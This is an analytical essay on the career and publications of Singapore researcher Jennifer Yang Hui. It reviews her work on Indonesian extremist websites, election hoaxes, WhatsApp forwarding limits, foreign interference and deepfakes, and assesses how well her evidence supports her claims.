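# Jennifer Yang Hui: career and writing on online extremism, disinformation and deepfakes

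## Education, career and early research on extremist websites in Indonesia

Jennifer Yang Hui is a Singapore researcher who has written on online extremism, election falsehoods and manipulated media, mostly in Indonesia. She did this work at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank at Nanyang Technological University. By 2014 she was working in one of its research units, the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS). CENS says it was founded on 1 April 2006 and does policy research on national security, with programmes on cyber and homeland defence, social resilience and radicalisation. It works closely with government, and a secretariat in the Prime Minister's Office supported its November 2014 workshop on social media. Yang Hui was one of the eight rapporteurs for the workshop report, *Emerging Trends in the Social Media Domain*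 (2015), by Cabuyao, Franco and colleagues.

Misinformation is false information, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads knowing it is false. Online harms are injuries that people or societies suffer through the internet, including from falsehoods, harassment, extremism and fraud. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Yang Hui uses looser categories. In *Fake News as Shared Challenge* (2018), her written submission to Singapore's parliament, she follows an RSIS report in treating "fake news" as a spectrum, from disinformation campaigns by foreign states to content that people invent for fun or money, and she warns that the categories overlap.

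### Degree, posts and research interests

Yang Hui's only documented degree is an honours degree in History from the National University of Singapore. It is listed, undated, in the author note to her working paper *The Internet in Indonesia*, which RSIS issued on 10 October 2008. The note also says that she was then a research analyst at RSIS and had contributed to the research and writing of the *Singapore Encyclopedia*. Her later author notes give a job title but no education, so a further degree is possible but unconfirmed.

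She published commentaries before the working paper. CENS's *Publications* page, which lists the centre's commentaries from 2005 to 2014, includes a 2007 piece on Indonesian counter-terrorism under the name Jennifer Widjaya Yang Hui. In 2008 she wrote with two co-authors about the banning of Jemaah Islamiyah, the Southeast Asian militant network behind the 2002 Bali bombings, and in 2009 with the terrorism scholar Kumar Ramakrishna about Southeast Asia's "war on terror". The page lists nothing by her for 2010 or 2011. From 2012 she wrote more widely, on strategic communication in Papua, negotiations over cyberspace, attacks on the Indonesian police, police reform, religious harmony, and the Indonesian military's counter-terrorism task force.

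She was an associate research fellow at CENS by 25 June 2014, when RSIS published her commentary *Indonesian Presidential Election*, so she changed posts between October 2008 and that date. She had the same title on 28 February 2018, when parliament received her submission.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank that has published her articles, lists her research interests in an undated biography, *Jennifer Yang Hui*. They include the role of social media in contemporary Indonesia and the evolution of social media architecture, which is roughly how platforms are built and how that changes. She is also interested in epistemology and "knowledge-making", meaning how people come to know things, and their implications for "digital maturity". The biography doesn't define "digital maturity", but given what she published, it probably refers to how well people judge what they meet online.

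The best evidence of her later output is a second CENS list, *Disinformation and Online Harms*, which covers January 2018 to July 2024. Eleven items carry her name, seven of them from 2020, including her articles on deepfakes and other manipulated images. The first is a March 2018 policy report on countering fake news, and the last is a report dated 8 April 2021 on a webinar series. The list omits an article on WhatsApp that she wrote for the Lowy Institute, so the lack of later items does not prove that she left CENS or show when. She has probably left, because an undated copy of the RSIS staff list does not include her among its associate research fellows and analysts, but her present post is unconfirmed.

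### The 2008 study

RSIS analysts were already reading extremist websites daily as part of their job when Yang Hui wrote her working paper. Taipei Times (2009) carried a news agency report on five of these analysts, all women, who between them knew Arabic, Malay and Indonesian. In her paper, Yang Hui examined how many Indonesians could see these sites at all. The journal *Studies in Conflict and Terrorism* published the study two years later as a 21-page article, *The Internet in Indonesia* (Yang Hui, 2010).

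Her training in history shows in how she reads websites, much as a historian reads archival documents to work out what people were thinking at a certain time. From a site's content she tries to infer who runs it, what the group believes, whom it is addressing and what it may be planning. The working paper names fourteen sites. Half are blogs on free hosting services, and the rest include a discussion forum, a militant media outlet called Arrahmah, the site of Hizbut Tahrir Indonesia (the local branch of an international movement for a caliphate) and two sites devoted to the Palestinian cause.

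Yang Hui drew her information about users, rather than texts, from Merlyna Lim, then an assistant professor at Arizona State University, who had written at length on the internet in Indonesia. Much of it comes from an interview Lim had given elsewhere. Lim described the typical user as young, urban and more often male, though the number of women was growing. Yang Hui also asked Lim directly whether people could be building radical sites in internet cafés. Lim answered that this was possible but improbable, because the organisations behind such sites had good support and could use webmasters working from an office or from home, and a full website took more time than a café customer could buy. People could more plausibly run blogs, mailing lists and forums from cafés, because these needed little skill, café owners rarely watched what customers did, and a casual onlooker would struggle to tell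 a jihadist page from an ordinary Islamic one.

The cafés mattered because, by the time of the study, about 1,500 of them supplied 60 to 70 per cent of the country's internet access. Indonesia had its first internet connection in 1983, at the University of Indonesia, its first commercial provider in 1994 and its first internet café in 1996. About 25 million people, some 10 per cent of the population, were now online, five million more than in 2006. Around 38,000 villages still needed both a telephone line and the internet. Yang Hui took these figures from other sources. The café numbers come from a regional internet registry's newsletter of February 2007, and the user total from the head of the Indonesian internet providers' association.

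Hui's main argument was that a website could do little to influence the general population, whatever its content, when nine in ten Indonesians were offline. She found some support for this in the groups' conduct. Hizbut Tahrir Indonesia advertised its 2007 caliphate conference on its website, but also organised simultaneous parades in several cities, which reached people who would never see the site.

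Yang Hui concluded that most of the sites served as propaganda. They dwelt on the suffering of Muslims abroad, in Palestine, Chechnya and southern Thailand, and presented jihad as a simple remedy. One downloadable wallpaper from Arrahmah read "Jihad solves everything". Hizbut Tahrir Indonesia republished news items with its own hostile commentary, and some readers expressed anger at the United States in the comments. Open appeals for money were rare, though some sites sold books and other merchandise. A few sites carried instructional material on hacking or, from early 2008, on violence. Yang Hui judged the material on violence technically poor, but saw its appearance and the interest it aroused as a sign that Indonesian sites were becoming more like their Middle Eastern counterparts.

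In the paper's closing pages, she argues cautiously that people who say extreme things online may have no wish to act on them. She adds that many were probably more occupied with getting by in a hard economy, though she offers no evidence for this. People differ in how readily they turn to violence, and the internet is only one of the things that can lead them to it. She ends by saying that this might well change within a couple of years if the number of users kept climbing.

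### How far fourteen websites can carry the argument

Close reading of a small set of sites is a good way to learn what they contained, and it can reveal connections between them without any need for visitor numbers. Yang Hui found the same letter by three of the Bali bombers on two sites, and she found that one blog regularly reposted another site's material and advertised that site's magazine.

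Claims about extremist websites in general are harder to support, because Yang Hui gives no rule for choosing the fourteen. They may have been a large share of the sites that existed. Nirmala (2013), in an article about another RSIS analyst for the Singapore newspaper *The Straits Times*, put the number of terrorism websites in Indonesia in 2007 at around 15. But the two counts cover different kinds of site. Yang Hui uses "radical", "extremist" and "hard-line" more or less interchangeably, and her fourteen include the sites of a Palestinian solidarity committee and of a movement that publicised its conferences with street parades, as well as a forum that openly promoted hacking as jihad. The finding that "most" of the fourteen were propaganda outlets therefore depends heavily on which sites she included.

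The paper's weakest part is its analysis of audience. Through an online search, Yang Hui found charts of readers' countries for three of the sites. She describes the sites' reach as "predominantly international", which is hard to reconcile with her own charts, where Indonesia accounted for 93 per cent of the readers of Hizbut Tahrir Indonesia's site. She also writes of a significant number of readers in other parts of the world, but the charts give only percentages, with no totals, so they don't show how many foreign readers there were. She concedes that visitors from places like Japan and the Czech Republic may have arrived at random.

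Similarly, she takes a rise in articles addressed to women as a probable sign of more women readers, though it might equally mean that the men running the sites wanted to attract them. She does have view counts for the forum, where the Bali bombers' statement of purpose drew fewer views than other postings about jihad. Content that looks alarming to an analyst may have held little interest for its intended readers.

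Low internet access limited the share of Indonesians whom the sites could influence, which is a useful corrective to talk of mass radicalisation online. It is much less relevant to terrorism, for which a handful of recruits is enough. Ten per cent of the population was still 25 million people, and by Lim's description they were disproportionately young and urban. National access rates also have no bearing on individual cases such as Yang Hui's own opening example, Abdul Basheer, a former law lecturer in Singapore who set out to join fighters in Afghanistan after absorbing extremist ideas from the internet.

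### From websites to social media

Seven years later there was enough evidence to test her conclusions. *Online Activism and Social Media Usage Among Indonesian Extremists* (2015), a report by the Jakarta-based Institute for Policy Analysis of Conflict (IPAC), traced the history of extremists' internet use in Indonesia. It cited Yang Hui's journal article for the early growth of the internet, the share of access that ran through internet cafés and the fate of the hacking forum. Indonesian extremists began with mailing lists around 2000. Between 2004 and 2009 they took up live chat channels, then websites, blogs and password-protected forums. Their use of Facebook and Twitter rose sharply after 2010 as smartphones spread, and supporters of Islamic State later relied on WhatsApp and Telegram as well. *Social media and terrorism in Indonesia* (2012), by another RSIS analyst, Nur Azlin Mohamed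 Yasin, had already noted that members of the closed forums were appearing on social media, where they reached a wider audience and softened their image.

Internet access had by then reached 28.3 per cent of the population, nearly three times the figure Yang Hui worked with. IPAC found that recruitment still generally began face to face, in religious study groups, and that members used messaging afterwards to strengthen the friendships. Low internet access was therefore probably not what had held the websites back. Extremists could meet easily in Indonesia, and meeting let them vet newcomers. The few groups that looked for members on Facebook were among the least competent. Attempts to teach violent skills over the internet had also failed. IPAC counted only two "lone wolf" attacks up to 2015, one of them a failed bombing in 2006 by a man who seems to have radicalised himself through online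 reading.

Yang Hui was right that the sites were mostly propaganda and that agreement online seldom turned into action, but trust between recruiters and recruits explains this better than the shortage of connections she cited. She was also right to expect change. IPAC adds the qualification that social media let anyone with an account become a propagandist, so the message reached far more people than before. This trend has continued. An April 2026 post on the *Indonesia* page of VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, describes militant songs circulating as background sound on Indonesian TikTok.

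Yang Hui's own research also moved to social media, where she encountered the access problem again. Before Indonesia's presidential election of July 2014, consultancies were forecasting the result from the tone of posts about each candidate. In her June commentary for RSIS, she advised caution because software misreads informal language, opinions may change before polling day, and the method misses people who are not online, who tended to be older and poorer. As an example of such misreading, she told Board (2014), in the Channel NewsAsia report *Private firms turn to social media to predict Indonesian election winner*, that an algorithm may score a sarcastic remark as praise.

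The forecasts were almost exactly right. PoliticaWave, a Jakarta consultancy, had given Joko Widodo 53.8 per cent, and the official count gave him 53.2. Yang Hui reported this in a follow-up, *Indonesia's Future Elections* (2014), three weeks after the vote. She added that the same firm had come within a tenth of a percentage point of the result in the second round of the 2012 election for governor of Jakarta, where most opinion polls had picked the loser. These results count against her warning about access, at least in practice. Perhaps offline voters split much as online ones did, or perhaps several errors cancelled out. In the follow-up, she does not try to find out which, but she does ask whether forecasters should face demands for rigour and public accountability.

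For some years she combined the study of extremism with the measurement of online opinion. Her chapter *Social Media Analytics for Intelligence and Countering Violent Extremism* (2016) was published in an edited book on radicalisation in the digital era. In May 2018, a 36-hour standoff in Indonesia between prison officers and inmates linked to Islamic State renewed debate over social media's role in violence. That November, she wrote for VOX-Pol on "crowdsourcing terror" in the country. By then she had also begun publishing on election falsehoods.

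## Research on election falsehoods, foreign interference and the pandemic, 2018 to 2021

### Law and other measures

In March 2018, a week after Yang Hui's submission reached parliament, RSIS published *Countering Fake News*, a policy report she wrote with four colleagues. Both texts discuss what a government can do about online falsehoods and how much it should expect the law to achieve.

Several governments were then proposing or passing laws to hold technology companies and individual users accountable for fake news, and to curb bots, which are automated social media accounts. The report supports such laws but recommends combining them with measures on three time scales. Before an event such as an election, governments should prepare specifically for it while keeping in regular contact with industry, civil society and regional forums. During a crisis, they need fact-checkers and a communications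 plan that they can adapt quickly. Over the long term, they should teach media literacy, encourage people to share information responsibly, and define what technology companies are responsible for. An article on the website Different Truths lists the same long-term measures and gives the CrossCheck project as an example of large-scale fact-checking. In that project, 37 newsrooms in France and Britain worked together to debunk false stories during the French elections.

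Haciyakupoglu, Yang Hui and colleagues (2018) give three reasons why fake news now has more impact: cheap publishing on the internet, social media, and "artificial intelligence (AI) agents", probably bots, that automate the work of human propagators. They concede that it was too early to gauge the effect of the new laws, and the same doubt applies to the other measures. They argue for combining laws with other measures because each has its own difficulties. That is a reason not to rely on either alone, but it doesn't show that the combination works.

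In her own submission, Yang Hui was warier of using the law. She accepted that existing legislation could deal with some kinds of fake news, such as falsehoods that people spread for money. But she thought that forcing technology companies to cooperate might backfire, because deleting a post can draw attention to it. Her example was China, where aggressive censorship had convinced some internet users that deleted posts were true. She suggested approaching the companies through independent grassroots groups instead.

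In May 2019 Singapore's parliament passed the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act. Any minister who finds a false statement of fact online can order the person who posted it to publish a correction or take it down, if the minister thinks that is in the public interest. Ministers can also make platforms carry corrections or block access. People who knowingly spread harmful falsehoods risk up to five years in prison, or ten if they use bots or fake accounts.

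Critics objected above all that ministers would decide what was false, even in disputes about their own conduct. The government replied that the law covers only statements of fact, not opinion, criticism or satire, and that the courts have the final say. That answers only part of the objection, because people must ask the minister to reconsider before going to court, and must obey the order in the meantime. A student quoted in CGTN's *Singapore joins global battle against 'fake news'* objected instead that the state would do better to teach people how to think. Under the 2018 report's approach, the state would do both. A correction order partly avoids the problem Yang Hui saw with deletion, since the original post stays up with the correction attached.

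Other countries also turned to legislation. *Trends in legislation against false and harmful information in the Asia-Pacific* (Tham, 2022) describes many new laws from the previous four years and more in preparation. In a later RSIS study, *A Review of Anti Misinformation/Disinformation Measures and Actions Taken by Governments* (2025), governments' measures fell mainly into legislation, task forces and public education, so a mixed approach is now common.

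### WhatsApp's forwarding limit

Most of the submission is about Indonesia, where people call online falsehoods of every kind "hoaxes". Yang Hui traced the country's online smear campaigns back to the 2012 election for governor of Jakarta, when they portrayed Joko Widodo and his running mate, Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, as communists and foreigners. Some of the later material came from businesses such as the Saracen Cyber Team, which created many social media accounts to spread hate speech for paying clients. Candidates also hired "buzzers" to spread their messages on social media. She described them as Twitter users with more than 2,000 followers who posted at rush hour, when their readers were sitting in traffic with their phones. Ordinary citizens also shared much of the false content, perhaps because they believed or enjoyed it. She thought researchers had given too little attention to private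 chat groups.

In January 2019 WhatsApp limited users to forwarding a message to five people or groups, down from 20, according to The Jakarta Post's *Facebook's WhatsApp limits users to five text forwards to curb rumors* (2019). The company announced the change in Jakarta, three months before Indonesia's presidential election. In *WhatsApp targets fake news*, an article for the Lowy Institute, Yang Hui wrote that the limit would be "only minimally helpful".

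She calculated that a user who forwarded a hoax to five WhatsApp groups of 256 people could still reach 1,280, and noted that many Indonesians had a second phone with a second account. This is correct, but she left out the important comparison with the old limit, under which the same user could have reached 5,120 people. The difference grows with each round of forwarding because every recipient faces the same limit. If every recipient forwarded the message to as many full groups as possible, the old limit would have allowed sixteen times as many deliveries in the second round.

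The change had more than the minimal effect she expected. Forwarding fell by 25 per cent afterwards, according to the International Institute of Communications' *WhatsApp limits message forwarding* (2020). In April 2020 the company let users pass on "highly forwarded" messages to only one recipient at a time. The spread of viral messages then fell by 70 per cent, according to Tariq's *Spread of viral WhatsApp messages drops by 70%* (2020). These figures include true messages as well as false ones, and they don't show what happened in Indonesia's election.

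Her better argument was that how people respond to a hoax matters more than how many it reaches. In the Indian city of Meerut, around 70 of 272 Muslim seminaries turned away vaccinators after a WhatsApp rumour that the vaccine caused impotence. In Indonesia in 2017, worried mothers forwarded rumours of child abduction without checking them, and mobs lynched suspected kidnappers. A falsehood can do great harm by reaching a few hundred frightened people, which a cap on forwarding would not prevent.

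She attributed the response to trust. Members of a private group know each other, so they share more freely and believe more readily, and she argued that Indonesians had come to trust personal networks over the government and the mainstream media. The evidence for this last claim is thin. The survey she had cited in her submission found that 67.2 per cent of Indonesians trusted the mass media. In later research published by ISEAS, a Singapore institute for the study of Southeast Asia, Indonesians named television and direct conversations with friends and family as their most trusted sources of election news, and rated social media platforms fairly low. They may also give a forwarded message less weight than a conversation.

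Yang Hui's remedy, which she had already proposed to parliament, was to change how people behave inside the groups. Administrators could warn members about false content, and anyone who spotted a hoax should feel able to say so. This makes sense if people believe hoaxes because they trust the sender, since they would also trust a friend who corrected them. But she gives no evidence that anyone had tried it successfully, and it could only work on people who have been fooled. Administrators would not encourage fact-checking in a group like The Family MCA, a WhatsApp group mentioned in her article that reportedly directed its members to send racist messages and computer viruses to chosen targets.

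### The 2019 elections

Eight days before Indonesia's 2019 election, Yang Hui and Pravin Prakash, another associate research fellow at CENS, published *Fake News in India and Indonesia's Elections 2019* in The Diplomat, comparing how fake news might affect the two countries' elections. For Indonesia, they relied mostly on counts of hoaxes. Mafindo, a volunteer fact-checking organisation, had recorded 61 per cent more hoaxes in January than in December, and the communications ministry reported more than 700 election-related hoaxes in March. For India, they described the ruling party's plan to run at least three WhatsApp groups for each of 927,533 polling booths, with the help of nearly a million volunteers.

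The article puts the theoretical reach of the Indian plan at 700 million people, roughly the number of groups multiplied by 256, the maximum group size. But it also gives the number of WhatsApp users in India as just over 200 million, so most of the places in those groups would have been empty or taken by people already in other groups. The Indonesian counts have a more common weakness, which is that they record what fact-checkers and officials found, and both look harder as an election approaches.

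The two authors call the effect on voters "not always straightforward" and report suggestions that hoaxes might cost targeted candidates votes or persuade people to stay at home. But turnout rose well above its 2014 level, although this was also the first time Indonesians chose their president and legislators on the same day.

A year later Yang Hui returned to the election in *Social Media and the 2019 Indonesian Elections* (2020), an 18-page chapter in ISEAS's annual survey of the region and her main work on the subject. The chapter examines how social media and electoral politics affected each other. Few Indonesians had been online when she studied extremist websites, but now 48 per cent of the population actively used social media, for an average of almost three and a half hours.

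The first part of the chapter describes how the word "hoax" became politically charged. Indonesians had used social media for smears since 2012, but the turning point came on 2 December 2016, when protesters at a huge Islamist rally in Jakarta demanded action against Purnama, by then governor and better known as Ahok. The rally raised fears that falsehoods could split the country, and news of disinformation in that year's American election added to them. By 2019 "hoax" had come to stand for division. The second part examines how talk of hoaxes became central to the campaign.

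Yang Hui attributes the success of hoax campaigns to anonymity, poor skills in judging information, and "horizontal trust", meaning trust in peers instead of institutions. She argues that accusations also did damage, because widespread talk of buzzers and cyber armies had created a climate of distrust. If she is right, a campaign against hoaxes can itself make people more suspicious of what they read, even when it is true.

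Her claims about consequences are weaker. The abstract of *Social Media and the 2019 Indonesian elections* acknowledges that the impact of hoaxes is hard to assess, then says that trust in electoral institutions suffered and that this formed the backdrop to the worst national election violence since 1999. But the loss of trust is just as hard to attribute to hoaxes. Prabowo Subianto, the losing candidate, disputed the result until the courts ruled against him, and a challenge like that can damage trust in an election even without social media. The evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim than the cautious word "backdrop" makes.

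Her recommendation had also shifted. In the Lowy article she wrote that the battle "must be fought outside the digital architecture", but in the chapter she says that neither regulating that architecture nor teaching digital literacy is enough alone, and calls for a combination of measures from different parts of society. Indonesia already had some experience of this. NATO StratCom COE's *Mitigating Disinformation in Southeast Asian Elections*, a comparative study of the 2019 elections in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand, found that digital disinformation had become more entrenched despite new legal, technical, social and educational efforts. Those efforts may have been too weak or too recent, but a wider range of politicians was also now paying professionals to spread manipulative stories, and making voters more digitally literate does little to reduce the supply of such stories.

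### The Muslim Cyber Army and its opponents

The Muslim Cyber Army (MCA), a loose collection of Islamist activists who present themselves as defenders of Islam, appears in Yang Hui's work from 2018 onwards. It was behind the WhatsApp group in the Lowy article. In *Toxic #Cybercampaigns* (2020), she and Jordan Newton asked what had become of the network after the election. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research organisation, published the article, though its own page for it names only Yang Hui as author.

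The MCA grew out of the 2016 campaign against Ahok, a Christian of Chinese descent, over remarks he had made about the Qur'an. Influencers set up branches in their home towns, and one activist ran training sessions for "cyber troops". After Ahok's defeat, the movement turned against President Widodo and supported Prabowo. It also practised digital vigilantism: members identified supposed blasphemers, called for the deletion of their accounts and harassed them. At its height in 2017, victims were beaten or dragged to police stations. An account published by Indonesia at Melbourne supports this description with better evidence. Volunteers from SAFEnet, a Southeast Asian free expression network, had followed the MCA since January 2017, interviewing victims and doing fieldwork, and found a systematic pattern of attacks. On 1 March 2018 the police announced the arrest of 14 members.

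In the autumn of 2020, Yang Hui and Newton found that the MCA was still active but now faced competition from government supporters, who had built up networks and media that promoted tolerance. Some of these supporters had adopted their opponents' methods, which Yang Hui and Newton call "militant pluralism". When police charged an Islamist supporter with leaking the home address of a pro-Widodo commentator, Widodo's supporters published the accused man's own details in revenge. After a stabbing attack on a moderate cleric, the pro-government site Seword accused the exiled leader of the Islamic Defenders Front of masterminding it, and other users shared a crudely edited picture linking the attacker to Hizbut Tahrir Indonesia. Police investigations showed that both stories were false.

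The second half of the article is its main contribution, because many accounts of online hatred in Indonesia would have covered only the Islamists. It also complicates the case for laws like Singapore's, because a government that decides which statements need correcting has little incentive to correct its own supporters.

The evidence is a series of incidents, which can show that both sides used these tactics but not how common the tactics were. One of the few figures in *Toxic #Cybercampaigns* is for a tweet about Chinese workers that received 1,700 shares and 4,600 likes, in a country with 160 million social media users. The authors also assume that people on each side live in "filter bubbles", where they hear only from those who agree with them, yet the two camps watched each other closely enough to retaliate. Their warning that online quarrels could lead to conflict offline is more persuasive,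 because they report that militant pluralists were already shutting down Islamist study groups.

### Foreign interference in Asia

Nearly all these falsehoods came from Indonesians. *Cases of Foreign Interference in Asia* (Rahman, Haciyakupoglu and colleagues, 2020) covers foreign ones. The cover of this March 2020 policy report lists a "Jennifer Yang" among its six authors. She is the same person, as the note on authors gives her full name and her post at CENS. RSIS also shortened her name when it listed the article by Yang and Prakash. According to the note, she completed a master's degree in Southeast Asian Studies at the National University of Singapore in 2010, on a scholarship, and worked at the National Archives of Singapore and at ISEAS before joining CENS.

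The report distinguishes foreign interference from ordinary influence. Foreign interference occurs when a foreign state or other body, with hostile intent, takes deliberate, covert and deceptive action to disrupt another country's politics. Soft power works by attraction, through culture, aid, trade or open diplomacy, and states generally accept it. A hostile information campaign is interference that works through information, for example by planting disinformation or using fake accounts to pass off a foreign view as local opinion.

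The authors then sort cases from across the region by tactic. Some fit the definition well. In 1964 a Singaporean businessman, Aw Kow, took a large loan from officials of a communist intelligence service to start an English-language newspaper, the *Eastern Sun*, and agreed that the newspaper would follow the lender's principles. Reuters found in 2015 that a Chinese state broadcaster was covertly backing at least 33 radio stations in 14 countries.

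Other cases fit badly. In 2015 the Chinese ambassador to Malaysia announced in Kuala Lumpur's Chinatown that his country would not "sit idly by" if anyone infringed its citizens' rights. The authors place this under covert funding and coercion, though the statement was public. They also include the "curious" rise in critical comments that Singapore's government noticed during a dispute with Malaysia in 2018. Nobody had shown who ran the anonymous accounts that posted the comments, and they may have belonged to angry Singaporeans.

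Rahman and colleagues recognize that the evidence is often unclear, and they report activists' fears that governments will use foreign interference as a pretext for silencing critics. They advise states to define "red lines" that foreigners may not cross. A state that draws them too broadly may harm trade and diplomacy and lead its citizens to think that it is restricting free speech. Being too lax, for example by allowing foreign political donations, invites disruption. This advice is sensible, but it leaves each state with the hard part, which is deciding where the lines should go. Rahman and colleagues don't indicate who wrote what, so Yang Hui's share is unknown.

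### The pandemic and the last reports

In 2020 Yang Hui also co-wrote two short RSIS commentaries on the effects of COVID-19. *Backwash of Uncertainty*, written with Cameron Sumpter and published on 12 May, describes groups that gained from the crisis by spreading blame or providing help. One popular Indonesian post claimed that Widodo's government had set aside 19 airports for infected Chinese migrants whom it was using as weapons. The Islamic Defenders Front was disinfecting villages and mosques, and a charity that supported Islamic State was giving food to families and teachers. Yang Hui and Sumpter wanted governments to give more room to civil society groups that could provide the same help without the ideology, such as the Gusdurian Network, which promotes interfaith tolerance and was handing out basic necessities.

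The commentary's attention to charity is welcome, because an extremist group that feeds people may win more loyalty than one that only posts propaganda. However, it has no evidence on whether the people who received food became more sympathetic. It also assumes that governments will tolerate independent groups once they become popular.

The second commentary, *Pandemic and Beyond* (2020), written with Teo Yi-Ling and published on 15 June, is about phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords, bank details or other sensitive data. Employees were suddenly working from home on less secure networks, and fraudsters posed as the health ministry's contact tracers or sent emails in the prime minister's name. Yang Hui and Teo argue that these attacks exploit human nature more than technical flaws, because a frightened reader doesn't examine a message carefully. They recommend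 training that covers "optimism bias", the belief that one is too clever to fall for a scam. They also suggest using AI tools to track sources of phishing and to tell real websites from fake ones. They don't mention AI elsewhere or discuss what criminals might do with it.

Her remaining works from these years are event reports. *The Age of Rages*, written with Nur Diyanah Binte Anwar, Cameron Sumpter, Gulizar Haciyakupoglu, Pravin Prakash and Romain Quivooij, covers a CENS workshop and is dated 29 April 2019 in *Disinformation and Online Harms*. *RSIS Webinar Series on DRUMS* (Yang, Leong and Tan, 2021) summarises three webinars that CENS held in December 2020. Yang, Leong and Tan were rapporteurs, so the opinions in it are those of the speakers.

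Several of the talks relate to her earlier arguments. Harris Zainul, a Malaysian analyst, had studied the articles on his government's fact-checking site and found that most false claims about the pandemic had spread through WhatsApp, followed by Facebook. Because WhatsApp encrypts its messages, fact-checkers there depend on tip-offs from users. Aribowo Sasmito of Mafindo described a chatbot that lets people submit doubtful articles from within WhatsApp, a practical version of what Yang Hui had been recommending since 2018. Hunter Marston, who spoke about Myanmar's 2020 election, described a fake news outlet that told its followers to copy and paste its pictures instead of forwarding them, which limits on forwarding do not prevent.

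Raymond Serrato's talk is a useful corrective to the interference report. He had analysed 445,570 tweets from a sample of accounts linked to two official Chinese accounts, looking for signs of coordination such as batches of new accounts and names ending in long strings of digits. He warned that such signs are only rules of thumb, since genuine political activity often looks coordinated too, and that public data may not reveal who is behind a campaign. The last webinar included a session on deepfakes. Yang Hui had been publishing on manipulated media, which includes deepfakes, since March 2020.

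## Her 2020 articles on deepfakes and manipulated images, and what happened afterwards

Yang Hui wrote three articles in 2020 on manipulated images and video, for International Policy Digest in March, the Lowy Institute in April and The Jakarta Post in December. In each, she contrasts deepfakes with simple edits, which are misleading changes made without AI, such as cutting words out of a real video.

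### Twitter's first label

On 8 March 2020 Twitter labelled a video as "manipulated media" for the first time. Someone had trimmed a speech by Joe Biden so that he seemed to endorse Donald Trump's re-election. In her International Policy Digest article *Tagging Manipulated Media in a Polarized World*, Yang Hui called the label a step forward but doubted that it would work.

Her main reason was that people choose content that suits what they already believe, so a warning may only harden their views. She cites the political scientist Markus Prior on media choice and the critic John Berger, who wrote that what we see depends on what we know. But neither point is about labels, and how people choose what to read is weak evidence of how they react to a warning on something already in front of them. Her better evidence is that Facebook had dropped its own "Disputed" tag, partly because it worried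 the tag might harden people's views, and begun giving readers more background on contested articles.

Her practical objections are stronger. Facebook had not labelled the same video, and Twitter's label did not reach people who received the clip on WhatsApp. Even on Twitter, the label appeared in users' timelines but not when they opened the tweet. She ended by calling for action on the social divisions that shape how people use technology, but her only concrete suggestion was to teach people to interpret images and video.

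The article also contains her first judgement on deepfakes, which was that it was too early to say whether they would become common. She knew of only one in politics, a Belgian socialist party's video of Trump urging Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. She argued that people who spread disinformation might well stick to easier methods, which made deepfakes "peripheral in the larger goal of disinformation".

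### Images and simple edits

Her April 2020 article for the Lowy Institute repeats this judgement almost word for word, but as part of a wider argument about images. People were communicating more through pictures and video, and TikTok had become the third most downloaded social media app. Yang Hui argues that images have a special emotional force, that people are bad at spotting manipulated photos, and that propagandists can get away with more in a meme than in text. Sentiment analysis software, which she had written about in 2014, was also poor at interpreting the message behind a picture. These claims are plausible, but she doesn't directly compare how well images and text persuade.

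She wrote that clients were increasingly hiring Indonesia's buzzers, whom she had described in 2018 as Twitter users, to work on Instagram as their audience moved there. Clients were also hiring "click farmers", who make posts look more popular than they are. She gives no figures for the move, but it fits her view of deepfakes, because someone who can already reach many people has less need of a sophisticated fake. Monash University's *Deepfakes, Trolls, and Cybertroopers* describes a "swarm" of buzzers still at work before the February 2024 election.

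Her main example is Ahok, who as governor of Jakarta gave a speech accusing his opponents of using religion as a campaign tool. In October 2016 a clipped video of the speech, which didn't require AI to make, spread on Facebook. Huge protests followed, and in May 2017 a court sentenced him to two years in prison for blasphemy.

Her account simplifies the case. Buni Yani, who posted the clip, added a transcript that left out one word, so that Ahok seemed to say that a verse of the Qur'an deceived people, when he had said that people were using the verse to deceive. Text therefore caused some of the damage in her leading example of the power of images. The court also convicted Ahok for words he had really spoken. The edit helped start the crisis, but Ahok's opponents had an election to win, and powerful groups were ready to exploit the controversy.

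The Biden clip is weaker evidence. Yang Hui writes that its effect was "still achieved", but she doesn't show that viewers believed it.

Both examples show that simple edits can do harm, but not that deepfakes would do less. Her conclusion depends on simple edits being easier to make, which was true in 2020 but could change as AI tools became cheaper. Simple edits also need suitable original material, such as Biden saying something that sounded like an endorsement once it was trimmed.

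She also judged deepfakes only as tools of disinformation. At a workshop that the human rights organisation WITNESS (2020) held for Southeast Asian experts, participants worried most about gender-based attacks on activists and journalists, and about related abuses such as sexual images made without any source material. Deepfakes are central to such abuse, whatever their role in election campaigns.

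Beyond labels, her April article proposed that governments prepare a crisis communications plan before elections, using memes, GIFs and videos. In the longer term, she wrote, the law might have to require technology companies to adopt digital provenance, a record attached to a file that shows where it came from and how it was changed. She wanted this in laptops and smartphones but expected resistance, because device makers did not know what it would cost or whether customers wanted it, and social media companies feared losing market share if they blocked unverified content. She also called for more research in media forensics, the detection of manipulated files, with recruitment from abroad, hackathons to attract students, and help from fields such as art studies. She wanted digital literacy programmes to teach people to understand and create visual messages.

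Some of these proposals address the problem she describes better than others. Forensic software looks for signs of alteration, but a trimmed video may contain very few because every remaining frame is real. Provenance records are more promising because they could show that a clip comes from a longer recording, if apps preserve them and viewers check them. Visual literacy might make people more suspicious of a clip like Ahok's, but they would still need the full speech to know what was missing.

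### The Rizieq clip

The Jakarta Post published Yang Hui's *Preparing to counter the challenges of deepfakes in Indonesia* on 17 December 2020. Rizieq Shihab, the leader of the Islamic Defenders Front, had returned to the country, and a new round of online fighting had broken out. An Instagram account posted a clip in which he called President Joko Widodo "Jokodok", a pun on the Indonesian word for frog. The account said the clip was a deepfake, and some hardliners believed Rizieq was a victim of the technology. Other users soon doubted the claim. The clip was edited from a video from a 2015 religious parade, where he had spoken at length against communism and liberalism. Yang Hui notes that it was "neither a deepfake" nor widely shared.

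Her call to prepare for deepfakes, eight months after she had called them peripheral, is probably a change of emphasis rather than a change of mind. Her example is again a simple edit, and she had already asked for provenance and forensic research in April. She could think deepfakes a minor problem in 2020 and still want Indonesia to be ready for them.

Rizieq's defenders falsely blamed AI for an embarrassing recording. This is an example of what the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend", in which real footage becomes easier to deny as people learn about deepfakes. Yang Hui's two earlier articles omit this harm, which can occur even when nobody has made a deepfake.

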